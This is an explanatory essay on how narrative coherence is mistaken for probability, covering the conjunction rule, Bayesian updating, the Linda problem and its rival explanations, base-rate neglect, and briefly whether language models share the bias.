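# Narrative coherence mistaken for truth in human and machine reasoning

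## What makes a story coherent, and what makes it probable

People judging whether an account is true can seldom check every part of it. They often rely on how coherent it is, meaning whether one event leads to the next and whether the people in it have reasons for what they do. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, mostly because it can lead people to rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. Philosophers have argued for longer about whether the habit is a mistake, since true accounts are usually coherent. More recently, researchers have raised the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can produce coherent accounts of almost anything on request.

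Suppose someone forecasts that a firm will fail within the year. On its own, the forecast gives a listener little reason to accept it. The forecaster then adds that the founder will quit. The lenders, who trusted the founder more than the accounts, will withdraw their credit, and without credit the firm will be unable to pay its suppliers and will fail. The forecast is now much easier to believe, because every step has a cause and the lenders have a motive.

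It has also become less likely to come true. Suppose the founder quits with probability 0.3. If that happens, the lenders withdraw with probability 0.5, and if they do, the firm fails with probability 0.6. The whole story has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. Suppose too that the firm's chance of failing for any reason, including lawsuits and warehouse fires, is 0.15. Out of a hundred firms like this one, the bare forecast of failure would be right for about fifteen, and the story would be right for about nine of those.

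The longer version may appeal to people because it supplies a cause. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) suggests that when a story does this, people find it more natural to judge how probable the effect is given the cause than how probable the cause and effect are together. For the firm, the probability of failure given the causes is 0.6, while the probability of the causes and failure together is 0.09. Even people who don't confuse the two numbers can overestimate the second, because the higher number comes to mind and raises their estimate.

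### Two meanings of coherence

Narrative coherence is the degree to which a story is consistent, plausible and complete, with its events joined by causes and motives. A consistent story contains no contradictions, a plausible one unfolds as such events usually do, and a complete one has no obvious gaps. Research on jurors breaks down what they look for in more detail. People can judge coherence without using numbers.

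A set of probability judgments is probabilistically coherent when the judgments together obey the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 must give a dry day 0.3, but the rules don't dictate the choice of 0.7. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people with different knowledge may properly assign different probabilities to the same event, and that probability theory only constrains how one person's probabilities relate to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a school of thought built on the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

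An account can be narratively coherent without being probabilistically coherent, and vice versa. A listener who gives the firm a 0.15 chance of failing, hears the story of the founder and the lenders, and gives that story a 0.2 chance has a coherent story but incoherent probabilities. A list that gives a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, a die a one in six chance of showing a four, and both together a one in twelve chance is probabilistically coherent but contains no story. Probabilistic coherence doesn't guarantee truth either. A person who is certain that the moon is hollow, and gives it no chance of being solid, is probabilistically coherent but wrong.

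The listener who answered 0.2 broke the conjunction rule, by which "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding events to a story cannot make it more probable, because every case in which the founder quits, the lenders withdraw and the firm fails is also a case in which the firm fails. This holds even when one event causes the next. The best-known example of people breaking this rule is the Linda problem, a question about an imaginary bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman warned that an attorney who guesses at a motive or method may make a case more convincing by making it more coherent, although the guess cannot make it more probable.

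Causal links can still affect how probable a story is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes several attempts to define coherence exactly. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest, a standard that almost no everyday set of beliefs meets. In 1946, C. I. Lewis required only that the rest, taken together, make each belief more probable. The entry gives the example of a robbery suspect, John, who was at the scene, owns the right type of gun and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these facts follows logically from the other two, but any two of them make the third more likely.

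The firm's story meets Lewis's condition in the same way. The founder's exit and the lenders' withdrawal, taken as a single claim, have probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Failure also has probability 0.15. If the claim and the failure were independent, the probability of both would be 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02. Because the loss of credit helps to bring the firm down, the true figure is 0.09, four times as high. A connected story is therefore more probable than the same events would be if they were unrelated, but it cannot be more probable than its least probable part, and people get this second comparison wrong.

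### Guessed details and known details

So far every detail has been a guess. A detail that somebody has actually found out works differently, because it can raise the probability of everything connected with it. Bayes' rule gives the amount, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

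The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before considering the evidence. The best source for them is often the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives a standard example in which Joe is drawn at random from a population where 3% of people use heroin. He gets a positive result on a test that detects 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users. The prior odds that he is a user are 3 to 97. A positive result has probability 0.95 if he is a user and 0.10 if he is not, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 28.5 to 97, a probability of about 0.23. Joe is still probably not a user, even though the test raised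 the odds almost tenfold. Someone who considers only the test result, and forgets how rare heroin use is, will be far too sure that he is one.

We can apply the rule to the firm by supposing that the founder really has quit and the lenders really have withdrawn. In the imagined hundred firms, both events happen to fifteen, of which nine fail and six survive. Both therefore occur in 9 of the 15 firms that fail (0.6) and 6 of the 85 that survive (about 0.07), a likelihood ratio of 8.5. Multiplying the prior odds of failure, 15 to 85, by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 0.6.

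Adding the founder's exit and the lenders' withdrawal to the forecast as guesses lowered its probability from 0.15 to 0.09, but learning that both have happened raises the probability of failure to 0.6. The same sentences can describe these events in either case. A storyteller who begins with "the founder may quit" and two sentences later writes "with the founder gone" has turned a guess into a fact without any new information, and a reader following the plot may not notice.

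Some details are not evidence either way. If failing and surviving firms are equally likely to have a founder who wears blue ties, the tie has a likelihood ratio of one. It is nondiagnostic and should not change a reader's belief about whether the firm will survive, even if it makes the founder easier to picture.

### The thesis and the case against it

Bayes' rule describes how confidence ought to change in response to evidence. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking* (2011), Kahneman called people's actual confidence "a judgment of the coherence of the story" and denied that it measures the quality of their evidence. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011), he wrote that a person who sounds very sure "probably has a good story, which may or may not be true."

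He calls the mechanism he proposes "what you see is all there is". The mind makes the best story it can from the information at hand and takes little account of what is missing. A person who knows less can therefore end up more certain, because there is less evidence to conflict with the story.

Kahneman traces the idea to his service in the Israeli army, where he and a colleague assessed candidates for officer training by watching groups of eight try to get themselves and a long log over a wall. When their observations of a candidate formed a coherent picture, they felt certain how he would turn out. Every few months they compared their assessments with the views of commanders at the training school, and each time their forecasts proved only slightly better than blind guesses. Yet they felt just as certain about the next batch. Kahneman's memory of how sure he felt decades earlier is weak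 evidence for a general claim about the mind, but it illustrates the thesis that confidence depends on the coherence of the story. Evidence that should have lowered the assessors' confidence didn't, because it didn't change the story they had formed about each candidate.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about chance, made a related claim in *The Black Swan* (2007). In a passage that appears on LessWrong's *narrative fallacy* page, he uses the term "narrative fallacy" for people's difficulty in looking at a run of facts "without weaving an explanation into them". Taleb grants that explanations help people remember facts and make sense of them, but he sees a problem when an explanation "increases our impression of understanding". He is describing how people add explanations to a series of events, which happens before the question Kahneman addresses of how sure they are. If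 the firm does fail, the founder's exit will make a satisfying explanation, but that explanation will be wrong in six failures out of fifteen.

Together, the two claims form a testable thesis that confidence follows the quality of the story more than the quality of the evidence. This comparison is hard to test because good evidence and good stories tend to occur together in ordinary life. A researcher therefore has to vary them separately, by improving the story while keeping the evidence the same or by weakening the evidence while keeping the story the same.

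The best argument for the habit of treating coherence as a sign of truth is also that good evidence and good stories arrive together. Most events do have causes, and an account that contradicts itself must be false somewhere, so one whose parts support each other has at least passed a test that many false accounts fail. Kahneman does not dispute this. In the 2011 talk, he counted the mind's ability to settle on one coherent reading among its marvels before he turned to the drawbacks. Someone reading about streams and fishing takes "bank" to mean the side of a river without noticing that the word has another sense, and this reading is almost always right.

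Elgin (2005) gives this defence its most careful form in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*. She holds that people are justified in accepting an account because its parts support one another, but only if the best explanation of that support is that the account is at least roughly true. George Eliot's *Middlemarch* shows why she needs this condition. The novel is far more coherent than most honest reports of real events, but nobody believes it for that reason, because the novelist's skill explains the coherence. Elgin also points out that people sometimes confabulate, building a coherent narrative by overlooking whatever does not fit, and may not know they are doing it. To them, such a story can look just like one that is coherent because it is true.

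An older objection, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that for any coherent set of beliefs, one can conceive of another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it. A story in which a rival's new product brings down the invented firm could be as coherent as the one in which the founder's exit does. Coherence alone gives no way to choose between the two stories, so the choice requires outside evidence, such as the founder's letter of resignation or the rival's sales figures.

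Bayes' rule puts Kahneman's worry and Elgin's defence on the same scale. An account's coherence is evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio. If nine in ten true accounts are coherent but only three in ten false ones are, coherence triples the odds that an account is true. If a capable author reworks the false accounts until nine in ten of them are coherent too, the ratio drops to one, and coherence no longer changes the odds. How far to trust a coherent story therefore depends largely on how easily a false one could have been made just as coherent.

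### Why the question extends to language models

A language model can easily produce a coherent account. It is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction, adding each result to the text so far. Developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct. This training gives a plausible reason for concern, because the most likely next sentence in a text need not describe the most likely event in the world. After two paragraphs about a departing founder and nervous lenders, a collapse is a natural continuation, even if real firms rarely collapse. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This could make the problem worse, because later steps have to fit the earlier ones, and an early guess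 can end up being treated as a fact. But there are also reasons to expect the opposite. Predicting text well takes a lot of accurate knowledge about the world, including base rates, and a model that writes out its reasoning has room to multiply the probabilities, a step that a person caught up in the story skips.

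## The Linda problem

Many people also make mistakes on the Linda problem, which requires comparing probabilities but no arithmetic. Researchers now give it to language models as well. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman gave people this description and asked them to rank eight statements about her from most to least probable. Five were filler, such as that she sells insurance. The other three were that she is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both.

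Tversky and Kahneman wrote the sketch of Linda to fit a feminist well and a bank teller badly. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the conjunction rule "feminist bank teller" cannot be more probable than "bank teller". Yet of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the conjunction as more probable. Psychologists have argued about the cause of this conjunction effect for more than forty years.

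### Three ways of asking

Tversky and Kahneman put the question in three ways, expecting each to make the mistake harder to commit.

In an indirect test, no participant sees both statements. One group ranks a list containing "bank teller and feminist", another ranks a list containing "bank teller", and the experimenters compare the average ranks. Untrained students gave the conjunction an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The two groups' answers are inconsistent with each other, but no individual has contradicted themselves.

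In a subtle test, each person ranks all eight statements and so can notice that one of them includes another. The average ranks were the same as before, 3.3 and 4.4, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice and rank the conjunction lower.

Transparent tests put the two statements side by side or spell out how one includes the other. Tversky and Kahneman called these "increasingly desperate manipulations". The table lists the results for the subtle and transparent versions.

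| How people met the two statements | Participants | Share favouring "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| List of eight; no training in statistics | 88 | 89% |
| List of eight; one or more statistics courses | 53 | 90% |
| List of eight; doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |
| Choice between the two | 142 | 85% |
| Rating of each on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
| Rating of each; "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
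| Choice of which to bet on for an imagined $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rating of each; graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Only the graduate students in the last row mostly got the answer right, and they had the two statements in plain view. When given the list of eight, doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability did about as badly as beginners. Training helps people overrule their feeling about which statement is more probable once they see that the rule applies, but it doesn't seem to change the feeling.

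Untrained people often keep the intuitive answer even when someone shows them the logical rule it breaks. Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments. One pointed out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of them. In later interviews, most untrained students accepted the rule and didn't defend their answers. One explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

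Doctors judging patients did no better than students judging Linda. In one of five problems, a woman has a blood clot in the lungs after an operation. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom of this, and partial paralysis is a very unusual one. On average across the five problems, 91% of internists ranked a pair like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Most of another group of 24 physicians were surprised and dismayed when confronted with the same mistake.

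### Resemblance and causal links

The Linda problem depends on the personality sketch. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The detail that she is a feminist appeals to people because it matches the sketch. Nothing connects feminism with working in a bank, and the two stereotypes even clash a little.

The effect also occurs in problems without a personality description. In one, Mr F is a man picked by chance from a health survey in British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Being over 55 helps to explain the heart attack. To check whether this link mattered, Tversky and Kahneman split the two facts between unrelated men, so that Mr F had the heart attack and Mr G was over 55. The share of errors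 fell to 29%, although a randomly chosen Mr G is as likely to be over 55 as a randomly chosen Mr F.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a Mr P, a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible results of a police investigation by likelihood. Half were given the statement that he had killed one of his employees. The other half were given the same statement with the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". The killing ranked above drug addiction for 23% of the students given no motive and 50% of those given one, although the version with the motive excludes killings done from revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises the judged likelihood most when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader otherwise.

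These cases bear more directly on narrative coherence than the Linda problem does. Linda's sketch contains no events that lead to one another, and the conjunction only adds a detail that fits her character. Mr P's crime is a small story that includes his motive, and the forecasts that Tversky and Kahneman collected in 1982 were also small stories.

In April of that year they asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown that many. The geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating, were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional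 analysts. One group estimated a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47% chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

The gap was smaller for a third forecast. The analysts put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices, so mentioning the price rise adds less. If so, a detail matters most when it supplies a cause that the reader had not thought of.

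Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out an advantage of giving each group one version. The analysts who judged the suspension alone had not read about an invasion, so they could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". A drawback is that the analysts who read about Poland received an idea the others may not have had, and a forecaster who had overlooked Poland could sensibly raise the estimate on hearing of it. No single analyst, then, necessarily held contradictory beliefs. Still, a suspension could come about through Poland or in many other ways, so the estimate for the suspension alone should have been higher. Either its 0.14% was too low or the 0.47% for the version with Poland was too high, and in both cases some professionals misjudged how likely an event was because of how much of the story they had read.

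### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the Linda result to representativeness, the degree to which a case matches one's picture of a category. In their account, people who are asked how probable it is that Linda is a feminist bank teller judge how much she resembles one, and that judgment determines or influences their answer. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had a separate group of 88 students rank the eight statements by resemblance alone. As expected, 85% ranked "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last of the three. The average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

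The resemblance ranking is sound, because adding a feature that fits Linda makes the whole description fit her better. People can also tell resemblance from frequency when a question requires it. In one group of students, 65% thought it more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In another, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often.

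Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and the best-known critic of this research, objected that representativeness is too vague to explain much, because it doesn't specify what makes one thing resemble another or when the effect should appear. The high correlation could also have arisen because the students took "probable" to mean something like "fitting", and so answered nearly the same question as the resemblance group.

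### What people take the question to mean

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) developed this second explanation in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, nobody needs the description of Linda to compare "bank teller" with "feminist bank teller", so people look for another meaning that makes the description relevant. Dictionaries offer several, such as "plausible" and "credible".

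Eighteen students in Munich ranked the statements and then explained "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical. But the students gave their paraphrases after the ranking, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's next experiment doesn't have this weakness. Before asking about probability, they had some students rate how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. These students had already used the description and wouldn't expect to be asked the same thing twice, so they had reason to take "probable" mathematically. Of those who gave the ratings first, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who didn't. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the shares were 27% and 82%. The groups had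 only 22 to 24 members each, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer had no explanation for why the difference was so much larger among those who thought aloud, but both results favour their account.

One reply is to test people without using the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up on successive rolls within 20 rolls. The choices included RGRRR and GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a G in front. The shorter sequence turns up whenever the longer one does, yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, whose share of greens is closer to the die's. Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest that people may have misread this task too, and thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order. The longer option would then be the better bet, with a probability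 of 0.082 against 0.041. That reading fits poorly with the instructions, which asked for the chosen sequence on successive rolls.

People may also misunderstand the words "bank teller". Next to "bank teller and feminist", they may seem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case the usual answer is correct. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite an experiment in which Dulany and Hilton (1991) asked 61 people afterwards how they had understood the statement. Thirty-two had broken the rule, but only 16 of them had taken "bank teller" to leave Linda's feminism open. By that count, the true rate of error was 26%. This explanation fits the doctors less well. Of the 62 doctors Tversky and Kahneman asked, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

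Another remedy is to add "bank teller and not a feminist" to the list, so that nobody has a reason to read "bank teller" that way. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020), a review of three decades of this research, concludes that the change makes errors less frequent but still common. Results vary with the problem. When Morier and Borgida (1984) added such an option, the error rate barely moved in the Linda problem, from 80% to 77%, but fell from 77% to 49% in a similar problem about an accountant called Bill.

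The word "and" is also ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either, not just those who are both. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) argued that such readings explain many apparent errors. Tentori and Crupi (2012) repeated their procedure for checking how people understood the word, and two new experiments contradicted their results. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) had already let people bet real money on future events, reminding them that "both events must happen for you to win the money on this bet". Most participants still preferred a conjunction to one of its parts.

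Tversky and Kahneman thought it could make some sense to prefer the conjunction in conversation. If a friend asks what Linda is up to, "working in a bank and active in the feminist movement" is a better guess than "working in a bank", because it conveys much more and is only slightly less probable. They doubted that this could explain people's choices between bets or their numerical answers.

### Asking how many

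Asking about numbers of people instead of percentages reduces the effect more than anything else. In the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both had had one and were over 55. 65% gave the conjunction the higher figure. The share fell to 25% when the students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they were also asked for the number of men over 55 before the conjunction. Tversky and Kahneman thought that picturing individual men makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other.

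Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed the improvement to the wording, since "how many" can hardly mean "how plausible". They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the conjunction rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. They then kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that Linda, chosen at random from them, was a bank teller and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller. The rate of violations rose to 67%, so mentioning a definite number of people is not enough by itself to prevent the error. Part of the benefit also comes from asking people to estimate instead of rank, which they estimated lowers the rate by about 30 percentage points.

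However, the health survey is evidence that wording is not the whole explanation. "Percentage" is no more ambiguous than "how many", and Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves count it among the mathematical meanings of "probability". Yet 65% of students broke the rule when asked for percentages, compared with 25% when asked for numbers of men.

Counting also seems to help mainly when people see both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The second number can't be lower, because every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for "n". Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked the same questions about 2,000 words of text. Separate groups again gave a higher average for "ing"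 words, 425 against 212. People who answered both questions gave averages of 282 for "ing" and 457 for "n", and only 26% of them gave "ing" the higher estimate.

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about this, and in 2001 they ran experiments with the psychologist Barbara Mellers to try to settle it. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated this work with 1,032 participants in a preregistered study, with methods and predictions fixed before data collection. They asked for frequencies, gave different versions to different people, and compared "and" with the less ambiguous "and are". The conjunction effect appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James. The ambiguity of "and" did not explain the Linda result. The replication atlas behind FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists the outcome as mixed. The Linda result shows that asking for frequencies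 does not always remove the effect, at least when people cannot compare the two statements. Given the James result, the famous Linda sketch may produce the effect much more reliably than other sketches do.

### Support mistaken for probability

Misreadings explain some of the errors but leave many unexplained. *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2007) proposed another explanation, that people in these experiments soundly judge how much the evidence supports a hypothesis but report that judgment as a probability. Evidence supports a hypothesis, or "confirms" it in philosophers' terms, by making it more probable. The hypothesis can still be improbable afterward, as it was after Joe's positive drug test.

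Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 women of Linda's age, 10 are bank tellers and 2 of those are feminists. Of 1,000 women who fit her description, 5 are bank tellers and 4 of those are feminists. The description then doubles the probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller and halves the probability that she is a bank teller, but she is still more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller.

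| | Before the description | After it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.010 | 0.005 | about 0.5 |
| Bank teller and feminist | 0.002 | 0.004 | about 2 |

The description halves the odds that Linda is a bank teller and doubles the odds that she is a feminist bank teller. Both changes are possible because the description lowers the probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist from 0.008 to 0.001. The conjunction is still less probable than "bank teller" alone, as it must be. Someone who picks the conjunction is right if asked which statement the description favours, but wrong if asked which is more probable.

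This account is close to a precise version of representativeness. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) proposed measuring how representative evidence is of a hypothesis by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is also a common measure of support. The account makes a prediction that many rivals don't, because a detail can be very probable even when the evidence doesn't support it.

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes four experiments in which Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) used such details. In one, participants learned that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. People judged owning an umbrella more probable than giving music lessons, since nearly everyone owns one, but thought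 the degree gave more support to music lessons. Of those who wrongly chose a conjunction, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. When the question was about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person could ski and 21% that the person had a driving licence.

Crupi and colleagues (2018) gave 82 experienced internists the case of a man with long-standing anaemia whose red blood cells were of normal size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited blood condition, usually makes the cells small, and alcoholism usually makes them large, so the normal size counts against each of them alone. Together, their effects could cancel out and leave the average size normal. Of the internists, 68% ranked the combination as more probable than thalassaemia trait, 60% ranked it above alcoholism, and 49% ranked it above both. The list also contained "thalassaemia trait and no alcoholism",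 so they had little reason to read "thalassaemia trait" as excluding alcoholism. The doctors were right that the test results support the combination, but many of them rated this explanation, in which everything fits, as more probable than either of the conditions it requires.

People do seem to judge support better than probability. Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) surveyed 200 students at University College London to find out how common various traits, such as having freckles or liking cigars, were among the men and women. They then asked other students from the same university how probable each trait was for a male or a female student, and how much knowing the student's sex counted for or against their having the trait. The judgments of support were more accurate than the probability judgments and changed less when the students came back a week or so later. They also predicted whether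 the probability judgments would be too high or too low.

People in the violinist experiment may have chosen music lessons over umbrellas because music lessons are relevant to someone who has just heard about a violin degree, whether or not the evidence supported them. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, set out to correct this weakness. They varied the design to make the added detail relevant without changing its probability or its support, and people made the error more often. Schupbach, in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, had earlier gone further, concluding from three experiments that no account based on confirmation explains the effect satisfactorily. Support probably contributes, then, but people also favour a detail because it seems to belong in the conversation.

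### Noise and quantum probability

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people reason correctly about probability from unreliable memories. To judge how common something is, a person recalls a number of cases and counts those in which it happened. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading the memory and counting a case the wrong way. An event with true probability P(A) then gets correct counts from a share (1 − d) × P(A) of the memories and mistaken ones from a share d × (1 − P(A)). Adding the two gives their formula:

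average estimate of A = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

Suppose the noise level d is 0.1. "Bank teller", with a true probability of 0.005, gets an average estimate of 0.104, and "bank teller and feminist", at 0.004, gets 0.1032. The averages are in the right order but almost equal. Each individual estimate draws on a limited number of memories, so it varies around its average, and the conjunction will get the higher estimate nearly half the time. To raise that rate above half, Costello and Watts assume that conjunctions are somewhat noisier because they involve more chances for error. At a noise level of 0.15, the conjunction's average rises to about 0.153, well above the 0.104 for "bank teller".

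Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from a sum in which the noise should cancel. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. If all four judgments are equally noisy, the formula adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so people's average answers should also give zero. Costello and Watts asked people about everyday events such as the weather and found averages close to zero, even though the same people often broke the conjunction rule. The model also explains the results for Mr F and Mr G. Most men who have had heart attacks are fairly old, so "heart attack and over 55" is almost as probable as "heart attack" when both concern one man, and a little noise can reverse the order. The gap is wider when they concern two unrelated men, so reversals should be rarer, and they were.

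The umbrella result is a problem for this account. Nearly every mountaineer owns an umbrella, so "mountaineer with an umbrella" is almost as probable as "mountaineer", and noise should reverse that pair more often than "mountaineer" and "mountaineer who gives music lessons". But people made the error far more often with the music lessons. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, accept several of Costello and Watts's points but argue that recent experiments contradict the model on the conjunction effect. Tversky and Kahneman had rejected the general idea in 1983. When the statistician Dennis Lindley suggested to them that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", they replied that they did not share his optimism.

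Quantum models use the mathematics of quantum physics without assuming that the brain is a quantum device. In these models, answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next. Someone who first thinks of Linda as a feminist may then find it easier to imagine her as a bank teller, and the model can assign this pair of thoughts a higher probability than "bank teller" has when it comes first. Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argued that existing findings either contradict the approach or give it only limited support. Even a good fit would be limited evidence for the quantum approach, because Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, proved that non-quantum models can reproduce any set of answers to questions asked in sequence, provided they also let an answer change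 the state of mind.

### Which explanations make it an error about truth

If people took "probable" to mean "plausible", or "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, they made no mistake about Linda. They gave a sensible answer to a question the experimenters had not meant to ask. This is probably true of many people who gave the usual answer in the original version. Different interpretations of the wording are a poor explanation for the answers of the doctors, who said how they had read the list, or of people who bet on two events after being reminded that both had to happen.

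On Costello and Watts's account, noise produces false answers and coherence plays no part, so a dull conjunction should mislead people as often as a good story with the same probabilities. The quantum models describe how people arrive at an answer but don't address whether it is correct. There are at least as many bank tellers as feminist bank tellers, regardless of how people's thoughts about Linda combine.

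Under both the representativeness and confirmation accounts, people mistake a good fit for a likely truth. The confirmation account is more charitable, since it implies that people read the evidence correctly before they draw the wrong conclusion. It also explains why the habit persists, because a hypothesis that the evidence strongly supports is usually probable in ordinary life, and a doctor who judges by support will usually be right. The habit fails when the supported hypothesis was very improbable to begin with, or when the story needs several things to be true at once.

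Breaking the conjunction rule may be the less serious part of the mistake. With the invented numbers above, betting on "feminist bank teller" instead of "bank teller" turns a win into a loss in only one case out of a thousand. Thinking that Linda may well be a feminist bank teller is a much larger error, because the chance is only four in a thousand. Tversky and Kahneman regarded the broken rule as a symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever fits the description, which people can do without breaking the rule.

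## Descriptions and stories against base rates

Someone who forgets how few women are bank tellers will overestimate the chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky described it in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), ten years before they published the Linda problem.

Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of a student called Tom W., who is intelligent and orderly, writes dull prose with the odd corny pun, and has little sympathy for other people. The students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. More than 95% put computer science above humanities and education, although another group had estimated that only 7% of first-year graduate students were in computer science and 20% were in humanities and education. Given those estimates, the ranking is justified only if the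 sketch is at least about three times as likely to fit a computer science student as a student in humanities and education. The students were told that a psychologist had written the sketch from personality tests Tom took at school, but they had little faith in it. Their median estimate was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time.

The average rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with how closely another group thought Tom resembled the typical student in each field, and of −0.65 with the base rates. In a follow-up study, people also ranked the fields for a student called Don, about whom they knew nothing, and those rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the base rates. People knew roughly how common each field was, but did not use that knowledge when they had a description.

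### Engineers and lawyers

In their next experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people the base rates. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four with no interest in politics, who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

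Nobody needs to know how well Jack's description separates engineers from lawyers to check the answers. Both groups read the same description, so both should multiply their prior odds by the same likelihood ratio. The prior odds were 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other, so their final odds should differ by this factor:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

If people told there were 30 engineers give a description a 50% chance of belonging to an engineer, people told there were 70 should give it about 84%. The two groups' average answers over the five descriptions were actually 50% and 55%. Without any description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%.

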